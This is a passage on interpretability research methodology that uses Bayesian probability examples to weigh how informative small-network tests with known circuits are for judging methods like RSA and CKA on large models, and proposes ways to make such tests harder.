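Suppose a researcher thinks a method has a 0.5 probability of being reliable on a large model. If it is reliable there, it would pass a test on small networks with probability 0.95. If it is not, it would still pass with probability 0.6. After a pass, the researcher's probability that the method is reliable on the large model rises to 0.95/(0.95 + 0.6), or about 0.61. After a failure, it falls to 0.05/(0.05 + 0.4), or about 0.11.

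RSA failed a test of this kind on the networks of Lampinen and colleagues, and CKA failed one on the artificial data of Cloos and colleagues. We therefore can't tell what a large model has learned from either score alone.

The asymmetry depends on the small system being easier for the method, which is not always true. In experiments by Csordás and colleagues, linear interventions failed on the smallest networks but worked on the largest. If a reliable method had a 0.5 chance of passing the test and an unreliable one had a 0.3 chance, failure would lower the researcher's probability that the method is reliable only from 0.5 to about 0.42.

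Success is more informative on tests that unreliable methods are likely to fail. If an unreliable method in the first example had a 0.1 chance of passing instead of 0.6, success would raise the probability to about 0.90. Existing tests with known circuits are often not this demanding. *MIB* (2025), another benchmark for interpretability methods, notes that the tasks in these tests are relatively simple because people designed the circuits by hand. The circuits in Khan and colleagues' benchmark have about two components on average.

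Researchers can make these tests harder by implementing the same mechanism in several ways, adding irrelevant variables that correlate with the correct one, and using networks that must store many features in limited space. They should also include networks that perform the task without the mechanism, because otherwise a method that finds the mechanism in every network would get a perfect score.
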